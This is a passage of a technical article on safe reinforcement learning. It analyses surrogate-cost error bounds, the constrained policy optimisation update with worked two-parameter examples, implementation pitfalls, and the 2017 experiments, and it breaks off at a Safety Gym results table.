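*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) derives the same remainder for an agent's probability of success and identifies it with distribution shift. Each term of the remainder multiplies the change in how often the agent visits a state by the change in how costly its behaviour is there. Both factors are zero when the policies are identical, the second because a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. For a small update, each factor is roughly proportional to the size of the update, so their product is roughly proportional to its square. The surrogate omits only this remainder, so it has the right value and gradient at the old policy and agrees with the true cost to first order.

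### A ledge with two decisions

Suppose an episode has at most two decisions. The agent steps onto a ledge with probability $p$, and once there it acts carelessly with probability $q$, which incurs a cost of 1. All other actions have zero cost and there is no discounting, so the expected cost is $pq$. An update changes the probabilities to $p'$ and $q'$.

Under the old policy, the expected future cost is $pq$ at the start and $q$ on the ledge. The cost advantages follow directly.

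| State | Action | Cost advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Step onto the ledge | $q - pq$ |
| Start | Stay off | $-pq$ |
| Ledge | Be careless | $1 - q$ |
| Ledge | Be careful | $-q$ |

Averaged over the new policy's actions, the advantage is $(p'-p)q$ at the start and $q'-q$ on the ledge. The new policy reaches the ledge with probability $p'$, so the identity gives a change of $(p'-p)q + p'(q'-q)$, which simplifies to $p'q' - pq$, as it should. The surrogate uses the old probability of reaching the ledge, so it comes to

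$$pq + (p'-p)q + p(q'-q),$$

and the true cost exceeds it by exactly $(p'-p)(q'-q)$. The next table starts from $p = q = 0.1$, where the cost is 0.01.

| Update | Surrogate | True cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise to 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Both rise to 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Only $p$ rises, to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| $p$ rises to 0.5, $q$ falls to 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.025 | −0.02 |

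With a limit of 0.10, the second update looks safe under the surrogate but exceeds the limit by a wide margin. It is four times as large as the first update, and the surrogate's error is 16 times as large. Visiting the ledge more often doesn't cause error on its own, and if the agent also becomes more careful there, the surrogate overestimates the cost.

Belouadah and colleagues treat the second-order error as negligible for small steps, which is usually reasonable, but less so when the first-order change is itself close to zero. The surrogate is therefore a poor predictor of danger when the current policy looks very safe. If $p$ and $q$ both start at 0.01 and rise to 0.1, the surrogate is 0.0019 and the true cost is 0.01, about five times as much. If both start at exactly zero, the surrogate is zero for every possible update.

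Longer episodes make the problem worse. For the ten-move ledge, where an accident costs 20 and the limit is 1, the surrogate is $20\left[p^{10} + 10p^9(p'-p)\right]$. Raising the probability of "forward" from 0.5 to 0.8 in one update gives a surrogate of 0.14 and a true cost of 2.1. If the algorithm moves in steps of 0.05 and collects new data after each, the first mistake comes in the step from 0.70 to 0.75, where the surrogate is 0.97 and the true cost is 1.13. That still exceeds the limit, but by 0.13 instead of 1.1, and the algorithm can detect it from the next batch of data. These figures assume perfect knowledge of the old policy's costs, so errors from too little data would be additional.

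### Bounding the error

The true cost of a real task is unknown, so Achiam and colleagues bound the error instead. Their bound measures the change in policy by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities:

$$D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi'(a|s) - \pi(a|s)\right|.$$

A distance of 0.07 means that 7% of the probability has moved from some actions to others. The bound also needs the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state,

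$$\varepsilon = \max_s \left|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]\right|.$$

(This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the tail probability in a value-at-risk limit.) Corollary 2 of their paper then states that

$$J_C(\pi') \le L_C(\pi') + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{D}_{TV},$$

where $\bar{D}_{TV}$ is the total variation distance averaged over the old policy's states. The first term on the right is the surrogate cost, and the second is an allowance for its error.

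The proof starts from the remainder above. No state's average advantage exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, so the remainder is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the total absolute difference between the two visitation distributions. On the two-decision ledge, with both probabilities rising to 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. The chance of being on the ledge rises by 0.4 and the chance of being off it falls by 0.4, so the total difference is 0.8. The bound at this step is 0.32, twice the true error of 0.16, because it applies the full $\varepsilon$ to the safe ground as well.

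The visitation distributions themselves differ because the new policy sometimes chooses differently and ends up elsewhere. At each step this redirects some probability, and the proof assumes in the worst case that redirected probability never finds its way back. The discounted steps that follow add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which leads to

$$\sum_s \left|d^{\pi'}(s) - d^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\right].$$

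Substituting this into the remainder gives Corollary 2. The average on its right-hand side is over states the old policy visits, so an algorithm can estimate it from data it already has. Earlier bounds instead used the largest change in any state.

Trust-region methods usually measure the change in policy by KL divergence, the average under $\pi'$ of $\log(\pi'(a|s)/\pi(a|s))$. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

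$$D_{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}}.$$

The average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. So if the average KL divergence over the old states is at most $\delta$, the average total variation is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. With $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.07.

Now suppose an algorithm picks a new policy whose surrogate cost is within the limit $d$ and whose average KL divergence is at most $\delta$. (Constrained policy optimisation is built on this rule.) Substituting $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ into the allowance gives the worst case:

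$$J_C(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the numerator is $0.141 \times 0.99 \times \varepsilon$ and the denominator is 0.0001, so the new policy's cost could exceed the limit by about $1{,}400\varepsilon$.

### What a bound of 1,400ε is worth

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost at this discount is at most 100. The worst-case overshoot exceeds that unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.07, so for many updates the bound doesn't rule out any possible cost. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$, which raises the worst-case overshoot to about $5{,}600\varepsilon$, yet the cost stayed close to the limit, so the formula is a poor guide to typical overshoot.

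Using the bound as a real guarantee would require tiny steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon$ held at 0.1, guaranteeing an overshoot below 1 requires a $\delta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the usual 0.01. This is a slight exaggeration, since $\varepsilon$ normally shrinks with the update. Achiam and colleagues accept that steps small enough for the theoretical guarantee would be too small in practice, and they use a larger trust region.

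The bound shows that the overshoot is finite for a given $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$, and that it vanishes as the policies converge. It also shows that an update is riskier when the horizon is long, the behaviour changes a lot, or the new behaviour is much more costly than the old in some states. It doesn't show that the new policy will meet the limit, and its value isn't directly available during training, because $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all states, including those that the old policy never visited. *Align and Filter* (2026), which uses the corresponding bound for reward, notes that this maximum is hard to evaluate.

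A small average KL divergence doesn't keep $\varepsilon$ small either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that no limit on the average can control the maximum, using a case where the policy changes a lot in one rare state and nowhere else. If the old policy visits a state once in 10,000 steps, a KL divergence of 1 there adds only 0.0001 to the average, a hundredth of the usual limit of 0.01.

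KL divergence also does not measure how harmful an action is. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rare choice whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, and treats this as a small change that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits the ratio of new to old probabilities, blocks unnecessarily. That is often right for language. But if the choice is an accident that a robot could have at any step, the same change raises the share of 500-step episodes with an accident from 0.5% to 39%, while the KL divergence is about 0.004 in every state, well within a trust region of 0.01. The surrogate would reflect this increase if the cost advantages were accurate, but a batch of 100,000 steps used to estimate them would contain the accident only about once.

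Even the 1,400ε figure assumes accurate advantages. Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend the bound to tail limits in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* and point out that neither version accounts for errors in estimating advantages and costs from sampled episodes.

### When there is no horizon

Some machines run continuously, and for them the natural limit is on the average cost per step. The discounted cost turns into this average if one multiplies it by $1-\gamma$ and lets $\gamma$ approach 1. The true change in cost then settles at a finite value, but the worst-case overshoot per step becomes

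$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

which grows without limit. It is $14\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $141\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.999$. The cause is the assumption that redirected probability never finds its way back. Many real systems do recover, as when a walking robot stumbles and is back in its normal gait a few steps later.

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, replace the horizon with a measure of how quickly the system forgets where it was. With costs now averaged per step, their bound is

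$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[\bar{A}_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right] + 2\sigma^*\bar{\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\left[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\right].$$

Here $d_{\pi}$ is the long-run share of time the old policy spends in each state, $\bar{A}_C^{\pi}$ is the cost advantage measured relative to the average cost, and $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the counterpart of $\varepsilon$. The constant $\sigma^*$ is the largest value, over all policies, of $1/\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the policy's transition matrix other than 1. When an eigenvalue is close to 1, the effect of the starting state fades slowly. For a policy that starts within its limit, the worst-case overshoot is $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\sigma\bar{\varepsilon}$, which has no discount factor. Here $\sigma$ is the new policy's value of the constant.

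The idea is good, but the constant is too small for systems that mix slowly. Suppose a machine has a hot mode that costs 1 per step and a cool mode that costs nothing. At each step the agent chooses between two actions, which switch the mode with probability 0.01 and 0.99 respectively. The old policy always takes the first action and spends half its time in each mode. The new policy takes the second action about 1% of the time when the machine is hot, which raises the chance of leaving the hot mode to 0.02. The machine is then hot a third of the time, so the average cost falls by 0.167. Here $\sigma^*$ is 7.1, and the surrogate predicts a fall of 0.25. ACPO's inequality implies a fall of at least 0.21, so it is false in this case and errs on the unsafe side by overstating how much the cost falls.

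Two earlier papers have constants that pass this test. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) uses Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps needed to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run distribution. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (Dai and Gluzman, 2021) uses an ergodicity coefficient, which measures how far a disturbance to the state distribution can spread before it dies out. The table compares the limits these constants give on how much the machine's share of time in the hot mode can change.

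| | Constant | Change in time spent hot |
|---|---|---|
| True value | | 0.167 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | 7.1 | at most 0.036 |
| Dai and Gluzman | 33 | at most 0.170 |
| Zhang and Ross | 50 | at most 0.255 |

Dai and Gluzman show that their coefficient is the smallest constant that can work in this type of argument. Kemeny's constant is larger, and it is at least about half the number of states, so it is very large for any detailed model, even one where the next state doesn't depend on the current one. However, calculating Dai and Gluzman's coefficient requires the transition probabilities of the new policy, which nobody has run yet.

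The mistake in the constant doesn't affect how the ACPO algorithm runs, because the algorithm never calculates it. ACPO uses a surrogate and a small trust region. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, it kept close to the limit on a simple collecting task but had more violations on two larger tasks. The bound also assumes that every state remains reachable from every other under any policy, which is a more serious restriction for safety because a robot that can break itself permanently doesn't satisfy it.

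### Tighter bounds for whole episodes

Most cost limits apply to the undiscounted total of an episode, which the discounted bound doesn't cover. Recent work on large language models has produced bounds for this case, because a model's response is an episode with one step per token (a word or part of a word) and usually no discount. Qi and colleagues show that the surrogate's error is at most

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2,$$

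where $T$ is the number of steps, $\xi$ is the largest possible reward of an episode in absolute value, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance in any state. They derive it for text and reward, but the environment's own probabilities cancel out of the algebra, so it also holds for the total cost of a robot's episode.

On the two-decision ledge, $\xi$ is 1 and $T$ is 2. When both probabilities rise from 0.1 to 0.2, the error is at most 0.04. Adding this to the surrogate of 0.03 gives 0.07, which proves that the update keeps the cost within the limit of 0.10. When both rise to 0.5, the error bound is 0.64 and the update correctly fails the check.

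The factor $T(T-1)$ makes the classical bound very large for long responses. For a response of 4,096 tokens, a reward between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, Li and colleagues calculate that the classical bound on the error is 1,677. The classical proof adds up the total variation from every earlier step, so its allowance for drift in states grows in proportion to the number of steps and can pass 1, the largest possible total variation. Li and colleagues instead add up the KL divergences and apply Pinsker's inequality to the sum. The resulting allowance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the bound on the error grows as $T^{1.5}$ instead of $T^2$. A bound based on a single measure of how much the whole response has changed grows only as $T$, if that measure stays fixed.

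In their example, the best of these bounds is 4.1, about 400 times smaller than 1,677. This is still more than the maximum reward of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that length. With the same divergences, it would fall to 1 at about 1,000 tokens and become informative at shorter lengths.

This is less useful for robot training, where trust regions are much looser. A $\delta$ of 0.01 lets the policy shift up to 7% of its probability at each step, which could change about 35 choices over a 500-step episode. The KL divergence between whole episodes could reach about 5, at which point the old and new policies may produce almost entirely different episodes. No bound based only on the size of the change can then constrain the cost much.

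## Constrained policy optimisation, step by step

A bound based only on the size of an update ignores its direction, although two updates of the same size may have opposite effects on cost. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, limits the size of each update and uses the data to choose its direction. It extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard method that has no cost limits and takes the step with the highest predicted reward inside the trust region.

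CPO looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward among those whose surrogate cost is within the limit $d$ and whose average KL divergence from the old policy is at most $\delta$. Solving this exactly for a neural network is impractical, so each iteration solves a simpler version:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate from the batch how the reward, the cost and the agent's behaviour respond to small changes in the policy's parameters.
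3. Calculate the best step that meets the limit or, if no step in the trust region can meet it, the step that lowers the cost most.
4. Shorten the step until it passes a check against the batch.

### Four estimates from one batch

Step 2 produces the gradients $g$ and $b$, the number $c$ and the matrix $H$. The reward gradient $g$ gives the change in the surrogate reward per unit change in each parameter, and the cost gradient $b$ does the same for the surrogate cost. The number $c = J_C(\pi) - d$ is the policy's current cost minus the limit, so it is negative when the policy is under the limit. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the parameters affect behaviour. For a small parameter change $x$, the average KL divergence between the old and new policies is about $\tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}Hx$.

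The matrix $H$ takes the most computation to handle directly. The ant's policy in the 2017 experiments had about 4,500 parameters, so its $H$ would have about 20 million entries. The solution only requires $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, and the conjugate gradient method approximates both by repeatedly multiplying $H$ by a vector, without storing or inverting $H$.

Estimating the cost gradient requires the most care. Achiam and colleagues estimated advantages by blending recorded costs with the predictions of a cost critic, with a setting between 0 and 1 controlling the blend. At 1, the estimate relies on the recorded costs of the rest of the episode, which are noisy. A setting of 1 worked for their simplest agent, but on the more complex robots it made the cost gradient much too large, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. They settled on 0.5 for those robots, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

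Overestimating the cost gradient is dangerous, probably because it makes too small a correction look sufficient. If a policy is 0.1 over its limit and the estimated gradient is twice its true size, CPO proposes a step that should remove the whole excess but removes only half of it.

### Solving for the step

With these estimates, the simplified problem is

$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}Hx \le \delta.$$

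The objective and the cost limit are linear in $x$ and the trust region is quadratic. Searching directly for $x$ would mean searching over thousands of parameters. CPO instead solves the dual problem, which has one unknown weight for each constraint: $\nu$ for the cost limit and $\lambda$ for the trust region. For given weights, the best step is the one that maximises

$$g^{\top}x - \nu\left(c + b^{\top}x\right) - \lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^{\top}Hx - \delta\right),$$

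and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = \frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g - \nu b).$$

CPO follows the reward gradient minus $\nu$ times the cost gradient, and $\lambda$ sets the step length. There are $m + 1$ weights to find for $m$ costs, so only two when there is a single cost.

For a single cost, a formula gives both weights. Let $q = g^{\top}H^{-1}g$, $r = g^{\top}H^{-1}b$ and $s = b^{\top}H^{-1}b$. The number $r$ is positive when reward and cost rise together, which is the usual dangerous case. If the best step uses up both the cost limit and the trust region, then $b^{\top}x = -c$ and $x^{\top}Hx = 2\delta$. Substituting the formula for $x$ into these two equations gives

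$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - c^2/s}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{r + \lambda c}{s}.$$

If the TRPO step already meets the cost limit, $\nu$ is zero and CPO takes that step. (The appendix of the 2017 paper states the result for a minimisation problem and leaves out the ½ in the trust region, so its $r$ has the opposite sign and its $\delta$ corresponds to $2\delta$ here. Both differences are easy to miss when writing code.)

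### A case with two parameters

Suppose the policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix, $g = (1, 0)$, $b = (1, 1)$ and $\delta = 0.02$. The trust region is then a circle of radius 0.2. Only the first parameter affects the reward, but raising either one raises the cost.

Let $c = -0.05$, so the policy is 0.05 below its limit. TRPO would take the step (0.2, 0), which raises the predicted cost by 0.2 and puts the policy 0.15 over. For CPO, $q = 1$, $r = 1$ and $s = 2$, so the formulas give $\lambda \approx 3.59$ and $\nu \approx 0.41$. The step is

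$$x = \frac{(1, 0) - 0.41\,(1, 1)}{3.59} \approx (0.164, -0.114).$$

The predicted cost rises by 0.05, which uses up the slack exactly, and the step keeps 82% of the reward gain. It does so by lowering the second parameter, which reduces cost without affecting reward. Shortening the TRPO step until it met the limit would give (0.05, 0) and keep only 25%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of $c$, with everything else unchanged.

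| Excess $c$ | Step | Weight $\nu$ | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | (0.200, 0) | 0 | +0.200 | +0.200 |
| −0.05 | (0.164, −0.114) | 0.41 | +0.164 | +0.050 |
| 0 | (0.141, −0.141) | 0.50 | +0.141 | 0 |
| 0.20 | (0, −0.200) | 1.00 | 0 | −0.200 |
| 0.28 | (−0.120, −0.160) | 4.00 | −0.120 | −0.280 |
| 0.50 | (−0.141, −0.141) | recovery step | −0.141 | −0.283 |

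A step inside the trust region can change the predicted cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta s}$, which is 0.283 here. If the policy has more slack than that, CPO takes the plain TRPO step, however steeply the cost is rising. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) object to this in *Embedding Safety into RL*, because the constraint has no influence until the policy is close to the cost limit.

### Why CPO computes the weight afresh

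The weight $\nu$ does the same job as the multiplier in a Lagrangian method, in that it sets how much reward a unit of cost is worth. The difference is where it comes from. In primal-dual optimisation (PDO), the penalty method from the Ant-Circle run, the multiplier carries over from one iteration to the next:

$$\nu_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \nu_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Achiam and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.01. A policy that is 10 over its limit then adds 0.1 to the multiplier per iteration, so moving from 0 to 1 takes ten iterations. In Ant-Circle that is about 2,000 episodes, all of them with a policy at twice its limit, and a fixed penalty of 1 turned out to be far too small for that task.

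CPO solves for $\nu$ at each update from the latest $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$ instead of carrying a multiplier over from the previous update, so there is no multiplier learning rate to tune. In the table, the weight goes from 0.41 to 4 as soon as the measured excess goes from −0.05 to 0.28. This fast response matters most when the agent has just acquired a new skill, as in the Ant-Circle run.

The drawback is that CPO's weight depends only on the current batch, so it reflects all the noise in that batch's measured cost. A multiplier that accumulates over many iterations averages out some of this noise. Recomputing the weight also doesn't help with a danger missing from the batch. If no episode reached the ledge in the earlier toy example, neither $b$ nor $c$ reflects it.

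### When the limit is out of reach

With $c = 0.5$, even the best step in the trust region lowers the predicted cost by only 0.283, so the simplified problem has no solution. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the recovery step,

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which lowers the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows. In the example it is about (−0.141, −0.141), and it leaves the policy about 0.22 over the limit. If the gradients stayed the same, the next update could remove the rest in the ordinary way.

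The recovery formula follows from the ordinary step. As the excess approaches 0.283 from below, $\nu$ grows without bound and the reward gradient matters less and less, until the ordinary step becomes the recovery step. The recovery step loses reward because it undoes whatever behaviour was raising the cost, including useful behaviour. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a variant that mixes the reward gradient back into the recovery direction. This should protect some of the reward, but it can't lower the predicted cost as much for the same step length.

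When there is more than one limit, the recovery step needs an order of priority. Tangri and Calliess's extension of CPO to tail limits restricts both the average cost and the tail. If one step can't bring the average within its limit, the algorithm lowers the average and leaves the tail for later. If one step can bring the average within its limit but can't satisfy the tail condition, the algorithm lowers the tail measure as far as possible while keeping the predicted average within its limit. It returns to pursuing reward only when one step can satisfy both limits.

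CPO switches to recovery only when it can't meet the limit in one step. At $c = 0.20$ in the table, the policy is over its limit but one step can still meet it, so CPO chooses the step that does so with the best reward. The shortest step that meets the limit is (−0.1, −0.1), which would lower the reward by 0.1. CPO instead takes the longer step (0, −0.2), which meets the limit with no loss of reward. If the reward and cost gradients had pointed in less similar directions, the policy could have gained reward while returning to the limit.

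### Checking the proposal

CPO computes the step from a linear approximation of the surrogates and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, and both can be inaccurate at the end of the step. It therefore uses a backtracking line search: it applies the step provisionally, recalculates the surrogate cost and the average KL divergence on the same batch, and shortens the step if either violates its constraint.

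Implementations differ in the details. The code in OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, multiplies the step by 0.8 after each failed check and makes up to 20 attempts, the last at 1.4% of the original length. If the policy was below its cost limit, the surrogate cost may rise by no more than the slack, and the surrogate reward must not fall. If the policy was over the limit, the surrogate cost must not rise, but the surrogate reward may fall. If every attempt fails, the policy does not change.

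When the old policy is below the limit, shortening a step moves the update back towards a policy that meets the limit. When the old policy is above the limit, a shortened step corrects less of the excess, and a rejected step corrects none. The search can therefore accept an update that is predicted to leave the policy over the limit. It helps to log how often the search shortens or rejects a step, with separate counts for policies above and below the limit.

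The search also can't detect errors in the batch, because it uses the same states and estimated advantages that produced the step. It protects against bad arithmetic approximations but not against states the old policy never visited.

### Testing an implementation

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes CPO as more mathematically structured than a common Lagrangian method but more complex to implement. The sign convention is easy to get wrong, as in OmniSafe's published code, which defines $g$ as the direction that raises reward but calculates the weight as $(\lambda c - r)/s$, the formula for the opposite convention. In the two-parameter case with $c = -0.05$, this gives a weight of zero and a proposed step of (0.2, 0), the same as TRPO. The line search then shortens the step seven times, to (0.042, 0), which meets the limit but keeps 21% of the reward gain instead of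 82%.

The code also measures $c$ as the excess cost of a whole episode, but the predicted change in cost as an average per step. In a 1,000-step episode, a predicted rise of 0.01 per step adds about 10 to the episode's cost. If the policy is 5 below its limit, the update should fail the check, but the code compares 0.01 with 5 and accepts it. The same mismatch affects the test for whether the limit is within reach. Most of the time, the code therefore probably acts like TRPO when the policy is below the limit and takes recovery steps when it is above.

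An algorithm that switches back and forth like this will tend to overshoot for reasons unrelated to CPO's theory. Before trusting a library's version, or a comparison that used it, one can run the two-parameter case through the solver and check that it returns (0.164, −0.114). This check takes a few minutes and would have caught the sign error, but not the mismatch in units.

### What the theory covers

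Achiam and colleagues present CPO as guaranteeing that the policy nearly satisfies its constraints at every iteration. But their paper contains three versions of the update, and the guarantee weakens from one to the next.

The ideal version adds an allowance for error to the surrogate cost and requires the total to stay within the limit:

$$L_C(\pi') + \beta\sqrt{\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)} \;\le\; d.$$

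Here $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average KL divergence over the old policy's states, and $\beta$ is large enough to cover the worst case. The objective subtracts a similar allowance from the surrogate reward. If the first policy is feasible, every later one is too, and the reward never falls. The problem always has a solution, because the old policy satisfies the constraints. But nobody runs this version, because its steps would be far too small, as the previous section explained.

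The second version drops the allowances and uses a fixed trust region. It still has a provable limit on worst-case overshoot, given in the previous section, and a matching limit on how far the reward can fall. The proof requires solving the surrogate problem exactly, with exact advantages.

No theorem in the paper covers the version that runs on a computer, which uses estimates from one batch, linear and quadratic approximations, and an approximate solution for $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. The overshoot bound also does not apply to recovery steps, since it assumes an update whose surrogate cost is within the limit. For the corresponding step in their own algorithm, Tangri and Calliess prove only that the new cost is at most the current cost plus the usual allowance for error, so even a step designed purely to lower the cost is not proven to do so.

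Infinite data would remove CPO's sampling error, but not the error that comes from using the old policy's states in the surrogate. On the two-decision ledge, the surrogate gave 0.09 for an update whose true cost was 0.25, even with every advantage known exactly. Only the ideal version or a vanishingly small trust region removes this error as well, so Milosevic and colleagues seem to overstate slightly when they write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinite data.

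Because CPO's practical form departs from its theory, the case for using it on a real task has to rest on experiments. This doesn't make it a bad algorithm, since TRPO's practical form departs from its theory in the same way and usually works.

### Cost shaping

Because of these approximations, Achiam and colleagues recommend building in a margin. They replace the cost $C$ at each step with a larger one,

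$$C^{+} = C + \Delta, \qquad \Delta \ge 0,$$

and apply the limit to $C^{+}$. A policy whose shaped cost is within the limit has a true cost within it too.

The margin $\Delta$ is the predicted probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, which is more informative than simply using a lower limit. A small neural network predicts this probability from the current state, and the algorithm trains it further at every iteration on the episodes collected so far. The prediction horizon was 20 steps in most tasks.

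Shaping the cost helps especially when the original cost is sparse. If the cost is 1 outside a strip and 0 inside it, a policy that runs just inside the edge incurs the same cost as one that stays in the middle. The shaped cost is higher near the edge, and higher still when the agent is running towards it, so the batch can contain evidence of danger even from episodes where the agent never left the strip.

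The size of the margin depends on the predictor, which makes it harder to choose than a lower limit. In Ant-Circle, the team gave the prediction full weight. If the predictor predicted every excursion with certainty, one excursion would add about 20 to the shaped cost, twice the limit. In Ant-Gather, where the limit was 0.2, they multiplied the prediction by 0.01, so a perfectly predicted accident would add about 0.2. Changing the horizon or the weight in effect changes the limit.

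The predictor also has to learn from accidents, so it can predict the danger at the edge of the strip only after the agent has crossed it several times. For a hazard that no episode has reached, it outputs whatever the network happens to extrapolate. Cost shaping is valuable because it signals known dangers earlier, but it helps less with cost drift into unfamiliar states.

### The 2017 experiments

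Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks, Circle and Gather, with three agents: a point that moves on a plane, the four-legged ant, and a simple humanoid with 102 numbers describing its state. In Circle, the task from the Ant-Circle run, the agent runs around a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrow strip. In Gather, it earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They ran every combination except the humanoid in Gather.

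The table gives the settings, with the number of episodes per batch calculated for episodes of full length.

| Task | Steps per episode | Episodes per batch | Cost limit | Weight on predicted risk | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | about 770–1,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 200 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | about 3,300 | 0.1 | no shaping | 5 |
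| Ant-Gather | 500 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 |

A seed is a separate training run with different random numbers. All runs used a trust region of 0.01.

The first baseline, unconstrained TRPO, exceeded the cost limit in every task. This confirms that the limits mattered, because if the best-rewarded behaviour were already safe, the tasks couldn't show whether a constrained method works. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five tasks and kept it there. In the two point tasks, its average cost curve followed the limit almost exactly.

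PDO usually finished within the limit but often over-corrected or under-corrected during training, most visibly in the Ant-Circle spike. Achiam and colleagues also tried starting PDO's multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 in the point tasks, which kept the cost within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward. This would also be fragile elsewhere, because the multiplier falls again during safe periods.

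These results are encouraging, but the main comparison between CPO and PDO shows the true cost only for Point-Gather. The cost curves for the other tasks show the shaped cost, because that is what the algorithms constrained. In those tasks, a curve slightly above the limit may therefore not be a true violation.

The curves are also averages over seeds, so if the average sits on the limit, some individual runs were probably above it at any given moment. The closer tracking in the point tasks may be partly due to their larger number of episodes. With 200 episodes and a limit of 0.2, a batch of Ant-Gather contains about 40 bombs, and if the bombs are roughly independent, the measured cost has a standard error of about 16% of the limit. The same calculation gives 5% for Point-Gather.

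A separate test shows the true cost for CPO with and without cost shaping on the two ant tasks. Shaping generally brought the true cost closer to compliance, and the team report that it made up for almost all of the algorithm's approximation errors. CPO came close to meeting the limit even without shaping, so shaping helped but wasn't responsible for most of the result.

The last comparison was with fixed penalties. The team trained TRPO on Ant-Circle with the reward minus a constant times the shaped cost, for constants of 1, 5 and 50. With a penalty of 1, the ant maximised reward and ran up an enormous cost. With a penalty of 5, it minimised cost and never learned to earn any reward. (The 2017 paper prints this formula with a plus sign, which would have paid the ant for unsafe steps.)

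A finer search between 1 and 5 might have found a workable penalty, but each attempt takes a full training run, with whatever harm that involves. A constant penalty also has to suit the whole run, and in the two-parameter case the right weight ranged from 0 to 4 depending only on how far the policy was from its limit. A fixed weight of 1 would have produced no reward gain for a policy that still had slack. An ant that hasn't yet learned to run is in a similar position, since a heavy penalty outweighs the small rewards it can earn at first.

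The experiments are good evidence that solving for the weight at each update works better than guessing it in advance. The evidence against an adaptive multiplier is weaker, because it comes from only five tasks with one limit each, and from one simple rule for updating the multiplier and two learning rates. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) corrected the sign in the penalty formula and toned down some of the claims. He kept the finding that CPO generally enforced limits better than PDO, but confined it to "these experiments" and added that the full story was complicated. By then he had tested CPO on a harder set of tasks, where Lagrangian methods did better.

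## Why trust-region methods still break the limit, and the repairs

Achiam later tested CPO on harder tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, released in 2019. Its 18 constrained environments combine three simulated robots (a point, a small car and a four-legged robot, Doggo) with three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two hazard densities. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route. Each unsafe step incurred a cost of 1, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

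The table compares CPO with two Lagrangian methods, which add an adjustable penalty for cost to PPO and TRPO. The results are from the end of training and are relative to PPO trained without the cost limit. A return of 1 equals PPO's reward, and a violation of 1 equals PPO's excess over the limit.

| Robot | CPO: return, violation | PPO-Lagrangian: return, violation | TRPO-Lagrangian: return, violation |
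|---|---|---|---|
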